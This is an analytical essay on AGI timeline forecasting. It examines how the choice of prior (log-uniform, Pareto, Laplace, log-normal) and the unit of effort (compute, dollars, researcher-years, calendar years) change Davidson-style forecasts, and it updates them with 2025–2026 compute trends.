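### Two limits taken from biology

The lower limit starts from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, that 10¹⁵ operations per second would match the human brain at cognitive tasks. Davidson supposes that the first AGI will need at least that much computing power, and that its developers will have to run it for two weeks to debug it. Two weeks is about a million seconds, which gives 10²¹ operations.

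Both suppositions could be wrong. Engineers might find a design that needs less computing power than a brain, and 10¹⁵ was only Carlsmith's median estimate. The true minimum could also be much higher, because enough computing power to run such a system is no use until someone has trained it. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith calls training a substantial further challenge.

Moving the floor to 10¹⁸ or 10²³ changes the first forecast below by less than half a percentage point. The floor doesn't cancel out completely because the 20% above the ceiling is a belief from before the work began.

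The upper limit of 10⁴¹ operations is the same as in Davidson's evolution model and comes from Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra. Evolution produced human intelligence with that much computation, so a search on the same scale might do so again. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, this approach assumes that most of the effort of producing intelligence goes into finding the brain's initial structure and way of learning, whereas an estimate based on one human lifetime assumes that most of it goes into the learning itself. If engineers can find a good structure without repeating evolution's search, they will need far fewer operations.

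They could also need more compute. Evolution may have been lucky on Earth, and planets where it was unlucky have no observers to record the failure. The estimate also covers only nervous systems, while rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' surroundings too. A commenter in the forum thread *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* thinks this would add little, partly because Cotra's estimate was already so uncertain, with error bars that the commenter recalls as about six orders of magnitude in either direction.

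Davidson says he doesn't literally believe any of these biological hypotheses. He also uses 10⁴¹ inconsistently, giving AGI an 80% chance by that point in the log-uniform model and a 50% chance in his evolution model. He chose the lower figure partly to be conservative. If the log-uniform model also put 50% below 10⁴¹, all of its forecasts would fall by nearly half.

### From GPT-3 to 2036

The calculation starts in 2020 with GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ operations, 300 times the prior's lower limit, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude above it. The prior gives each order of magnitude 4% of the probability, so this range held 9.9%. The lack of success by then rules out that range, leaving 90.1% above it.

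The assumed fall in compute prices by 2036 adds two orders of magnitude to training compute, and the rest of the increase depends on how far spending rises above GPT-3's $4.6 million.

| | Largest run costs $100 million | Largest run costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude from falling prices | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Orders of magnitude from higher spending | 1.34 | 4.34 |
| Compute of the largest run in 2036 | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.5 × 10²⁹ |
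| Original probability in that range, at 4% each | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036, after dividing by 90.1%** | **14.8%** | **28.1%** |

Davidson published 15% and 29%. He counted 2.7 orders of magnitude as already passed, although a factor of 300 is only about 2.5. Using 2.7 gives 15.0% and 28.4%, and rounding could account for the remaining difference.

He considered $100 million conservative even in 2020, since spending on the largest training runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. The $100 billion came from the high end of a tentative forecast by Cotra. He thought no one would spend that much unless earlier systems had shown great promise. This makes the 28% hard to interpret. If companies were paying $100 billion for one training run, there would probably be other evidence that AGI was close, which the model doesn't include.

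### The same forecast in dollars

The forecaster could instead place the prior on the dollars spent on the largest run, converting both limits to dollars at the price per operation that GPT-3's developers paid. The lower limit would then be about $15,000 and the upper limit about $1.5 × 10²⁴. The limits are still 20 orders of magnitude apart, and the same 9.9% of the prior probability has been ruled out.

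A $100 million run is only 1.34 orders of magnitude more expensive than GPT-3, so a prior on dollars gives a 1.34 × 4% / 90.1% = 5.9% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 14.8% for a prior on operations. The forecast is lower because two of the 3.34 orders of magnitude of growth in operations come from falling prices, which a prior on dollars doesn't count. For the $100 billion run, most of the growth comes from higher spending, so the forecast falls proportionally less, from 28% to 19%.

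Defending the 6% requires believing that getting a hundred times as many operations for the same money brings AGI no closer. That would be a strange belief for a forecaster who set the limits by counting operations in brains. The dollar ceiling is also strange, because it is more than ten billion times annual world economic output.

The dollar and compute forecasts agree if we convert the ceiling to dollars at the price of compute when the largest run reaches it, rather than at 2020 prices. If prices and spending kept changing at the rates in the $100 million case, the largest run would reach 10⁴¹ operations after 84 years and cost about $48 trillion. That is seven orders of magnitude above the cost of GPT-3, while the ceiling at 2020 prices is 17.5 orders of magnitude above it. Spreading the remaining probability below the ceiling over seven orders of magnitude brings the dollar forecast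 back to 14.8%.

### Starting from 5 × 10²⁶

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is three-quarters of the compute that the $100 million case assumed for 2036. Developers covered nearly all of that case's 3.34 orders of magnitude in about five years instead of 16. In the forecasting model, that increase had a 14% chance of producing AGI.

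The largest run is now 5.7 orders of magnitude above the lower limit, so 22.8% of the original probability has gone and 77.2% remains. Each further order of magnitude has a 5.2% chance of success, up from 4.4% in 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Five more years at that rate would cover 3.49 orders of magnitude, so the chance of AGI is

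3.49 × 4% / 77.2% = 18%.

This growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to this lengthening. Removing that third from fivefold annual growth, on a log scale, would leave growth of 2.9-fold a year.

The supply of chips may also become a constraint. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together still used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so their share could double at least once more, but not many times.

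| Yearly growth of the largest run | Orders of magnitude in five years | Chance of AGI in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.51 | 8% |
| 2.5-fold, the growth in chip sales | 1.99 | 10% |
| 2.9-fold, if training stops getting longer | 2.33 | 12% |
| Fivefold, the trend since 2020 | 3.49 | 18% |

The choice between operations and dollars matters less now than in 2020. Training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for 78% of the orders of magnitude in fivefold annual compute growth, compared with only 40% in the $100 million case. With both limits priced at today's rates, a prior on dollars gives a 14% probability over five years, while a prior on operations gives 18%.

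### What is missing for 2026

Grok 4's training run is the largest with a known estimate, and somebody has probably done a larger one since. Epoch AI can include only models whose compute it can estimate. When developers disclosed too little for a direct estimate, it has sometimes inferred compute from a model's benchmark scores, but its summary of the largest known run still gives no figure for any of the leading models of 2026.

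Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and projects 2.2 × 10²⁹ for 2031. The post derives these numbers from assumptions about chips, data centres and training data, so they are much less reliable than an estimate based on a developer's own disclosures. The log-uniform model gives a 12% chance of AGI between those two compute levels, the same as for 2.9-fold growth from Grok 4.

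The missing estimates have little effect on the forecast, which depends far more on the future growth rate than on the starting point. With fivefold growth, starting from 1.3 × 10²⁷ instead of 5 × 10²⁶ raises the five-year chance only from 18.1% to 18.5%. Even if somebody has secretly completed a run ten times the size of Grok 4's, the chance would be 19%.

All of these forecasts assume that nobody has yet developed AGI. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This is one employer's test, but Davidson's definition of AGI covers virtually every cognitive task, so a model that fails at one organisation's work falls short of it. How close the models came doesn't affect the 18%, because the log-uniform prior uses only the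 amount of compute and the fact that nobody has succeeded yet. Someone forecasting AGI today would want to use much more evidence than that.

### Moving the ceiling

The table shows how the results change if Cotra's estimate is wrong by three or six orders of magnitude in either direction. Each row puts 80% of the original probability between 10²¹ operations and the ceiling, and starts from 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

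| Ceiling (operations) | Chance over the next order of magnitude | Five years of twofold growth | Five years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ | 8.5% | 13% | 30% |
| 10³⁸ | 6.4% | 10% | 22% |
| **10⁴¹** | **5.2%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| 10⁴⁴ | 4.3% | 7% | 15% |
| 10⁴⁷ | 3.7% | 6% | 13% |

A trillionfold error in the ceiling, from 10³⁵ to 10⁴⁷ operations, changes the forecast by a factor of 2.3. Lowering the ceiling by six orders of magnitude adds 12 percentage points to the fivefold forecast, while raising it by six subtracts only five. A forecaster who is unsure of the ceiling and averages over these rows would therefore get slightly above 18%.

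The chance for the next order of magnitude also rises as compute grows, if the ceiling stays fixed, because each order of magnitude that fails reduces the remaining probability, which the 4% is divided by. At 10³⁰ operations, 64% of the original probability would remain, and the chance would be 4/64, or 6%. At 10⁴⁰, 24% would remain, and the chance would be 4/24, or 17%.

The 20% probability above 10⁴¹ operations keeps success from becoming certain as compute approaches that ceiling. Its share of the remaining probability has grown from 20% at the start to 26% at Grok 4's level, and would reach 83% if AGI still hadn't been built at 10⁴⁰ operations. The forecaster would then think AGI probably needs more compute than evolution used, but the model doesn't specify how much more.

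Reaching 10⁴¹ operations would take 20 years of fivefold annual growth from Grok 4. If training costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a run of that size would cost more than a hundred billion times as much as Grok 4's. Growth in compute must slow long before it reaches that ceiling, so the 18% doesn't extend to later decades at the same rate.

### Can one training run stand in for a total?

Davidson used the largest training run as a proxy for total compute, but that leaves out smaller runs, failed attempts and experiments, so the two measures can diverge. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. GPT-5 therefore added no effort as measured by the largest run, even though OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research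 and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The biological limits don't determine which quantity to use, because they measure different things. The lower limit is the compute needed to run one system for two weeks. The upper limit is the total compute used in a history of search, including every lineage that never became intelligent, so it is closer to a field's total than to a single run.

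If the largest run always uses the same share of total compute, switching from the largest run to the total hardly changes the forecast. With a constant share of a tenth, the total is one order of magnitude closer to the ceiling, and the five-year forecast with fivefold annual growth is 19% instead of 18%. Recent spending is roughly consistent with a steady share. Epoch AI reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chip performance per dollar is improving by 49% a year, so operations are growing about 6-fold and 4.5-fold, compared with fivefold for the largest runs. But the spending probably includes the cost of running finished models for customers, which a total for research should leave out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of what five leading developers use for research, training and running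 models, which could eventually support a better total.

The largest run is a poor substitute for total training compute when the growth rate changes. Suppose the total consists of one record-sized run each year. After a long period of fivefold annual growth, it equals 1.25 times the latest run. If growth then slows to twofold a year, the total rises faster than the largest run for a while, so a prior on the total gives a 9% chance of AGI within five years, compared with 8% for a prior on the largest run. If the runs stop growing, the total still increases fivefold in five years, which gives a 4% chance. A prior on the largest run gives zero, however many more runs of the same size developers complete.

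## Do Pareto and Laplace priors avoid the problem?

Most of the disagreement between units has come from the ceiling, so a prior without a ceiling might seem to be the cure. The simplest is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of success during the next doubling of effort never changes. After x₀ units of failed effort, the chance of success by the time the total reaches x₁ is

1 − (x₀/x₁)^α.

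The positive exponent α sets how quickly the tail falls off. Each doubling has a 50% chance of success with α = 1 and a 29% chance with α = 0.5.

Here are the forecasts for the invented fifty-year-old field, with α = 1 in every measure:

| | Calendar years | Researcher-years | Dollars | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the total | 1 year per year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
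| Total in ten years ÷ total now | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.59 | 57.7 |
| **Chance of success in ten years** | **17%** | **39%** | **61%** | **98%** |
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 50 | 14 | 7.3 | 1.7 |

So the problem remains. The highest forecast is now only six times the lowest, compared with 22 times when the forecaster reused a thousandfold ceiling. But the ratio is smaller because the compute forecast is almost 100%, and the waiting time for a 50% chance still differs by a factor of 29.

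### A default exponent

Suppose that Y = cXᵏ, and that the difficulty has a Pareto distribution with exponent α in the old measure. The problem is unsolved at y in the new measure exactly when it is unsolved at the matching x in the old one. Since y₀/y = (x₀/x)ᵏ, the chance that it is still unsolved is

(x₀/x)^α = (y₀/y)^(α/k).

After the change of measure, the prior is still a Pareto, but its exponent is α/k. In the invented field, an exponent of 1 in researcher-years becomes 0.51 in dollars and 0.12 in compute, and all three priors give 39%. Keeping α = 1 after changing the measure is the same mistake as keeping three orders of magnitude of headroom.

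Choosing the exponent of a Pareto prior is similar to choosing the headroom of a log-uniform prior. Cotton-Barratt shows that the chance of success from one extra unit of effort is α/x₀ under a Pareto prior and 1/[x₀ × ln(b/x₀)] under a log-uniform prior. Three orders of magnitude of headroom therefore correspond to an exponent of about 0.14. An exponent of 1 is a very optimistic default because it corresponds to a ceiling only 2.7 times the present total.

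Cotton-Barratt doubts that anyone can work out the exponent from first principles, but suggests estimating it from a broad class of solved problems. The estimate will still depend on the unit of effort. The mathematical conjectures Bergal studied had a constant yearly chance of about 0.6% of being solved. That implies an exponent of 0.12 if effort on them grew by 5% a year, or 0.06 if it grew by 10%.

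A Pareto prior over calendar years still gives different forecasts from one over researcher-years, because its yearly chance of success falls as the problem ages. Raising the calendar exponent to 2.7 brings the ten-year forecast for the invented field up to 39%, matching the researcher-year forecast. But if the field then goes another fifty years without success, the calendar forecast for the following decade drops to 23%, while the researcher-year forecast stays at 39%.

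### A Pareto over waiting time

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a Pareto distribution over time in *Predicting AGI*. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *New Paper*, they explain that they wanted to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI would arrive. They compared this to predicting when an aeroplane will start taxiing to the runway, instead of when it will take off.

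Three reasons have been given for the Pareto prior: dimensional analysis, a connection to stable distributions, and Laplace's rule of succession with an unknown rate of success.

Dimensional analysis starts, like Jeffreys's argument, from ignorance of scale. If we know only that people have waited until time x, the chance that they will still be waiting at time z can depend only on the ratio z/x, so call it G(z/x). To be waiting at z, they must also have been waiting at any time y in between, which means that

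G(z/x) = G(y/x) × G(z/y).

The only smooth functions with this property are powers, so G(r) = r^(−α). The derivation works whether x is time, researcher-years or dollars, and it leaves α undetermined in each case.

A distribution is stable if the sum of several independent draws has the same shape as a single draw. Apart from the normal distribution, every stable distribution has at least one tail that falls off like a Pareto. Such a distribution might suit a project made up of many steps of very different lengths. However, waiting times add up only when people take the steps one after another, whereas researcher-years add up even when people work in parallel. This argument therefore bears on the choice of measure but doesn't settle it.

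Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution should make us put more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. How skewed the forecast is depends on how effort is measured. The chance of success within a tenth of the median wait is 9.1% for a Pareto over time with α = 1, and 6.7% for a Pareto over exponentially growing effort, whatever its exponent.

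### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed. After S successes in T trials, that chance is

(S + 1) / (T + 2).

Laplace's rule follows from assuming beforehand that every chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Open Philanthropy illustrates the rule with Laplace's own example, in which someone has seen the sun rise N times and knows nothing else about the universe. The chance that it will rise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

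Every trial on an unsolved problem has failed so far. After n failures, Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/2 gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m trials succeeds.

The forecast from Laplace's rule depends on what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Dividing the decade into more trials brings the chance closer to 50%.

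They disagree because they began with different beliefs. Before the observations, the first seismologist gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance, and the second gave it 1/11.

Now divide the past, of length T, into N trials. The chance that a further period t contains no success is

(N + 1) / [N(1 + t/T) + 1].

As N grows, this approaches T/(T + t), which is a Pareto with α = 1. Once the record contains many trials, further subdivision changes very little:

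| Years of failure so far | Chance next year, one trial a year | Chance next year, one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 1.92% | 1.96% |

A reader made this point in the comments on Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report. Assuming no AGI until 2028, the reader got a 10.4% chance of AGI by 2036 from yearly trials and 10.2% from daily ones. Davidson agreed, but observed that the unit stops mattering only after enough time has passed for Laplace's rule to assign a high probability to AGI having already happened.

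The early disagreement can also return later. Suppose a forecaster originally gave a 20% chance that the problem has no solution, and applied Laplace's rule to the other 80%. Under Laplace's rule, fifty years of failure are much less likely with daily trials than with yearly trials, so they raise the probability of no solution from 20% to 99.98% with daily trials, but only to 93% with yearly trials. The chance of success in the next ten years is then about 1 in 27,000 with daily trials and 1.2% with yearly trials.

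Sevilla and Erdil recommend using the continuous limit from the start. In their time-invariant rule, the chance of no success during the next t years, after S successes in a fixed period of T years, is

(1 + t/T)^−(S+1).

The paper derives the rule by applying Jeffreys's dv/v prior to the rate of successes. But if there have been no successes, this prior gives a zero chance of success over any finite period, just as a log-uniform prior does when its ceiling goes to infinity. The paper therefore adds one imaginary success, which makes the exponent 1 (half a success would make it 0.5). It warns that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait, or when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record.

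Their rule gives the same forecast whether effort is measured in years or days, but not if it is measured in researcher-years. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance of success in the next 16 years. If total researcher-years grow by 11% a year over that period, applying the rule to researcher-years gives 81%. A Pareto forecaster could remove the gap by converting the exponent, but Laplace's rule fixes the exponent at 1. Davidson instead chose his first-trial probability together with his definition of a trial.

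### Log-normal priors

A log-normal prior is the kind of bell curve that *Choosing priors* fitted to the length of a bacterium. It needs no ceiling, and it avoids the Pareto's assumption that the next doubling of effort is always equally likely to succeed. The forecaster must choose a median and a spread, which is the standard deviation of log difficulty.

A power relation multiplies both the spread and the logarithmic distance from the present total to the median by k, just as it multiplies headroom. Suppose that in researcher-years both are one order of magnitude. After cutting away the part of the curve below the present total, the forecaster gets these ten-year chances:

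| What the forecaster does | Researcher-years | Dollars | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses the same median distance and spread | 6.7% | 14% | 73% |
| Multiplies both by k | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Converts the median but not the spread | 6.7% | 3.7% | Below one in a billion |

The last row shows that a forecast can be badly wrong even when its median is right. Effort reaches the median in 47 years whether it is measured in researcher-years or, after the conversion, in compute. But compute growing at 50% a year increases by an order of magnitude in less than six years, so a forecaster who leaves the spread at one order of magnitude is claiming, probably unintentionally, to know the date of the solution to within about six years either way.

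Each prior thus depends on the unit through a different parameter, and exponential growth turns each into a different belief about dates:

| Prior over effort | Conversion when Y = cXᵏ | Belief about dates if effort grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | Multiply the headroom by k | Every year before the deadline is equally likely |
| Pareto | Divide the exponent by k | The yearly chance never changes |
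| Continuous Laplace | None possible, since the exponent is always 1 | The yearly chance never changes, and the growth rate fixes it |
| Log-normal | Multiply the spread and the distance to the median by k | A bell curve over dates, cut off at the present |

### Gott's forecast for humanity

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula without using trials. He reasoned that our position in time is unlikely to be special. If we see something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it. Its future will then be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

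Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, recalls trying this kind of reasoning on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. This one success proves little, because the interval was wide and he gave the prediction only an even chance of being right.

In the general form that Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) presents, the chance that the future lasts between a and b times as long as the past is

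1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1).

Setting a to zero gives the Pareto with α = 1.

Gott put the age of our species at 200,000 years, so he expected it to last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, maintains that this application of Gott's method should count births instead. With about 60 billion births so far, the 95% interval is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more. Scientific American gives a rate of about 130 million births a year for the past four decades, which makes it possible to compare the two:

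| | Counting years | Counting births |
|---|---|---|
| Total so far | 200,000 years | 60 billion births |
| Total so far, in years at today's pace | 200,000 | 460 |
| 50% interval for the future | 67,000 to 600,000 years | 150 to 1,400 years |
| 95% interval for the future | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 12 to 18,000 years |

The 50% intervals don't overlap. Using a higher estimate of 117 billion past births, Scientific American gets 295 to 2,659 years, which is still far below the interval calculated from elapsed years.

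According to What We Owe the Future's *The scope of human experience* (2023), humans have existed for 300,000 years, and close to one in ten of all the people ever born are alive now. A lifetime of 80 years is less than 0.03% of that period. These shares differ so much because the population has grown, and humanity had few births a year for most of its history.

The length of the births interval in years also depends on future population growth. Bostrom calculates that if the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for about 80 years, there is a 75% chance that humanity ends within 1,200 years. If the population falls drastically instead, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years.

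### Which count is right?

Bostrom counts births because the observer is a person. The population has grown, so most people so far have lived late in history, and a random person doesn't live at a random time. Gott partly accepts this. In the article where he counts years, he says that we are likely to live in a century with a high population. He also counts people instead of years when he puts our chance of colonising the galaxy at about one in a billion, because success would place us among the first billionth of all humans.

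*Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) calls Gott's arguments contradictory but accepts one of his conclusions as plausible and equivalent to Laplace's rule. It draws on statistical methods that predict new observations without assuming a particular distribution, and claims to find an objective standard for choosing between time, population and any other count.

Other critics think neither count can produce a forecast by itself. The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that Gott's rule holds only while we don't know the present age. Once we know it, we should take our prior over total durations and discard those shorter than the present age. A log-uniform forecaster does the same after a record of failure.

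Monton and Kierland's *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* helps clarify how the two methods differ. Gott's rule multiplies a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/t for a total duration t, by a second factor of 1/t, because a longer process contains more moments at which we might have observed it. The product is proportional to 1/t², which is the Pareto with α = 1. Bostrom objects that a longer process is also more likely to be under way when we look. If that cancels the second factor, it leaves the log-uniform prior, which again needs an upper limit.

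Monton and Kierland defend the rule for cases where we know nothing else about how long something lasts. They think the best argument for its prior is Jaynes's argument from scale. But a count of births can be rescaled just as a count of years can, so that argument gives no reason to prefer either unit. They also report an objection from the philosopher Elliott Sober. He considers it an empirical question whether we observe a process at a random point in its duration, and thinks someone without data on this should collect some.

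Research forecasts raise the same question. Another commenter on Davidson's report pointed out that if the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially, the median member of that group lives one doubling before AGI arrives. In the invented field, treating today as a random year of the field's life gives an even chance of success within 50 years, while treating today's work as a random researcher-year gives an even chance within 14.

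## Which measure should carry the prior, and what if one cannot tell?

Jaynes's argument from scale works equally well for years, births and researcher-years, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. The log-uniform prior belongs on the quantity that success causally depends on. The forecaster then has to estimate how fast that quantity will grow.

One way to find the right measure is to imagine changing one measure while the others stay fixed. If every mathematician's salary doubled tomorrow, total spending on the Goldbach conjecture would rise faster, but a proof would be no closer, so dollars are a poor measure for that problem. If the mathematicians all stopped work for ten years, a log-uniform prior over calendar years would still assign some chance of a proof to those years. That makes sense only if something else could produce a proof in the meantime, such as progress in a neighbouring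 field, so calendar years are at best a proxy for such unmeasured causes.

### A growth model

Davidson's case for researcher-years uses a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. Then

dA/dt = δLA^φ.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, earlier progress makes researchers more productive, and if it is negative, ideas become harder to find.

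Suppose φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over all the years since research began turns L into the cumulative total of researcher-years, R:

A^(1−φ) / (1−φ) = δR, so A = kR^(1/(1−φ)),

where k is a constant. This is a power relation. If the problem falls when technology reaches some unknown level, and the prior over that level is log-uniform, the prior over researcher-years is log-uniform too. With φ at 0.5 the power is 2, and 1% more research raises the level of technology by 2.01%. The forecaster doesn't need to know φ, because it cancels out like any other power. It matters only to someone who sets the ceiling as a level of technology and wants to convert it into researcher-years.

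The condition that φ is below 1 matters. If φ were exactly 1, the logarithm of A would rise in proportion to R. A log-uniform prior over technology would then be uniform over researcher-years, so each researcher-year would have the same prior chance of success. If φ were above 1, technology would become infinite after a finite amount of research.

The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from comparing growth in the number of researchers with growth in technology. In the model, technology grows at the rate δL/A^(1−φ). If φ were 1, this rate would rise in proportion to the number of researchers. The Open Philanthropy report notes that in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.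 Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that φ is below 1.

This evidence covers fields and industries where economists can measure progress. In AI, for example, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Nobody has a comparable figure for the Goldbach conjecture, so applying the model to it is an analogy.

Davidson also has to assume that the prior over the level of technology, A, is log-uniform, so that each 1% rise in A has the same prior chance of producing AGI. His model doesn't justify this assumption. He concedes that it is "not a trivial claim" and defends it by citing his uncertainty about the order of magnitude. But the level of technology can itself be measured in different units. For example, Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rises by a roughly constant number of points for each tenfold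 increase in training compute, so a prior that was log-uniform over index points would not be log-uniform over compute.

A smaller gap in the derivation is that it assumes technology was negligible when the count began. A field that inherits useful results from elsewhere starts with a positive A, which adds a constant to the right-hand side and bends the plot, much as the fixed $10 charge did in the cube factory. R should therefore include the earlier work the field builds on. Leaving it out matters less as the field's own research accumulates.

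### Work that can't be done all at once

In this model, 100 people working for 100 years achieve as much as 10,000 people working for one year. That is hard to believe if later results depend on earlier ones, and the Open Philanthropy report acknowledges that a total of researcher-years omits the benefit of spreading research over time. Large teams may also duplicate each other's work.

Economists allow for this by raising each year's effort, L, to a power λ between 0 and 1, so that technology depends on the running total of L^λ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) call this adjustment a parallelization penalty in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

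| λ | 100 people for 100 years | 10,000 people for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 |

The running total is in researcher-years at λ = 1 and in calendar years at λ = 0. The choice between these measures therefore depends on how much faster a larger team makes progress, and λ can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

When the number of researchers grows exponentially at rate g, the running total of L^λ grows at λg. That is another power relation, so a forecaster who converts the ceiling gets the same answer for any λ above zero. The value of λ matters when growth changes. In the invented field, with the researcher-year deadline of 142 years, if the number of researchers stops growing, the ten-year chance falls from 7.1% to 5.8% when λ is 1 and to 6.3% when λ is 0.5.

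### Two inputs at once

Some problems need more than one kind of effort, as in AI research, where researchers design experiments and computers run them. As an idea for future work, Davidson suggests defining a trial as a 1% increase in L^αC^(1−α), where L is labour, C is compute and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The growth rate of this product is a weighted average of the growth rates of labour and compute, though for large rates one has to average the logarithms of the growth factors. In the invented field, where researcher-years grow by 5% a year and compute by 50%, equal weights give growth of 25.5%. A forecaster who applied the thousandfold ceiling to the combined measure would get a 33% chance of success in ten years.

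At the other extreme, each input may be indispensable, as drivers and lorries are to a haulage firm. A second lorry is useless without a second driver, so the scarcer input limits total effort. In the long run, that is the input that grows more slowly. If researchers have been scarcer than compute throughout the field's history, total effort grows by 5% and the ten-year chance is 7.1%.

Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0 firms need fixed proportions, at σ = 1 the weighted average holds with constant weights, and above 1 the inputs are substitutes. Suppose σ is 2.58 and compute and researchers carry equal weight today. Compute's weight would rise as it grew faster than the number of researchers, and after ten years combined effort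 would be growing by 45% a year instead of 25.5%. With σ below 1, the growth rate would fall towards 5%. In both cases the weights keep changing, so combined effort isn't a power of either input, and a prior that is log-uniform over the combination is not log-uniform over researchers or compute alone.

Much of this is harmless as long as both inputs keep growing exponentially. If σ is 1 and the forecaster converts the ceiling so that every measure has the 142-year deadline, the combined measure gives 7.1% like the others. The combination matters when one input stops growing. If yearly compute stayed at today's level while the number of researchers kept rising by 5% a year, counting researchers would still give 7.1%, counting compute would give 2.8%, and weighting the two equally would give 4.0%.

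Cunningham and colleagues take the weights from budgets, because if a laboratory minimises its costs, an input's weight equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total number of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. With a weight of one-third on staff and two-thirds on chips, research effort grows between 2.8- and 3.2-fold a year. The range is narrow because staff and chips have grown at similar rates, so the choice between the two measures matters less for these laboratories than it did in Davidson's forecast, which had AI research growing by 11% a year.

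The figures are rough because the staff numbers include people who do no research, and the laboratories don't publish what share of research spending goes on running AI models as research assistants. The weights may also change over time. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), compute's share of research spending should rise as AI systems take over work from people.

Budgets also make dollars usable as a measure, provided one adjusts for the prices of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues show that growth in combined effort equals growth in spending minus growth in those prices. Adjusting for ordinary inflation would be wrong, because wages rise while compute gets cheaper. Suppose a field spends half its money on people, whose wages rise by 2% a year, and half on compute, where chips deliver 49% more operations per dollar each year, as they recently have. If its spending grows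 by 10% in a year, its effort grows by 33%.

### Can compute replace researchers?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the laboratories responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labour are substitutes. If they kept the proportions nearly fixed, the two are complements.

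The estimate of σ depended on the measure of compute. Counting operations gave 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. Counting the experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest models gave −0.10. Those models were growing so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it looks as though more experiments are of little use without more researchers, and vice versa.

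Changing the unit thus reversed the answer for the same laboratories in the same years. A forecaster faces the same choice of unit when placing a prior on research compute. The number of operations has been growing very quickly, but the number of full-size experiments may hardly have increased.

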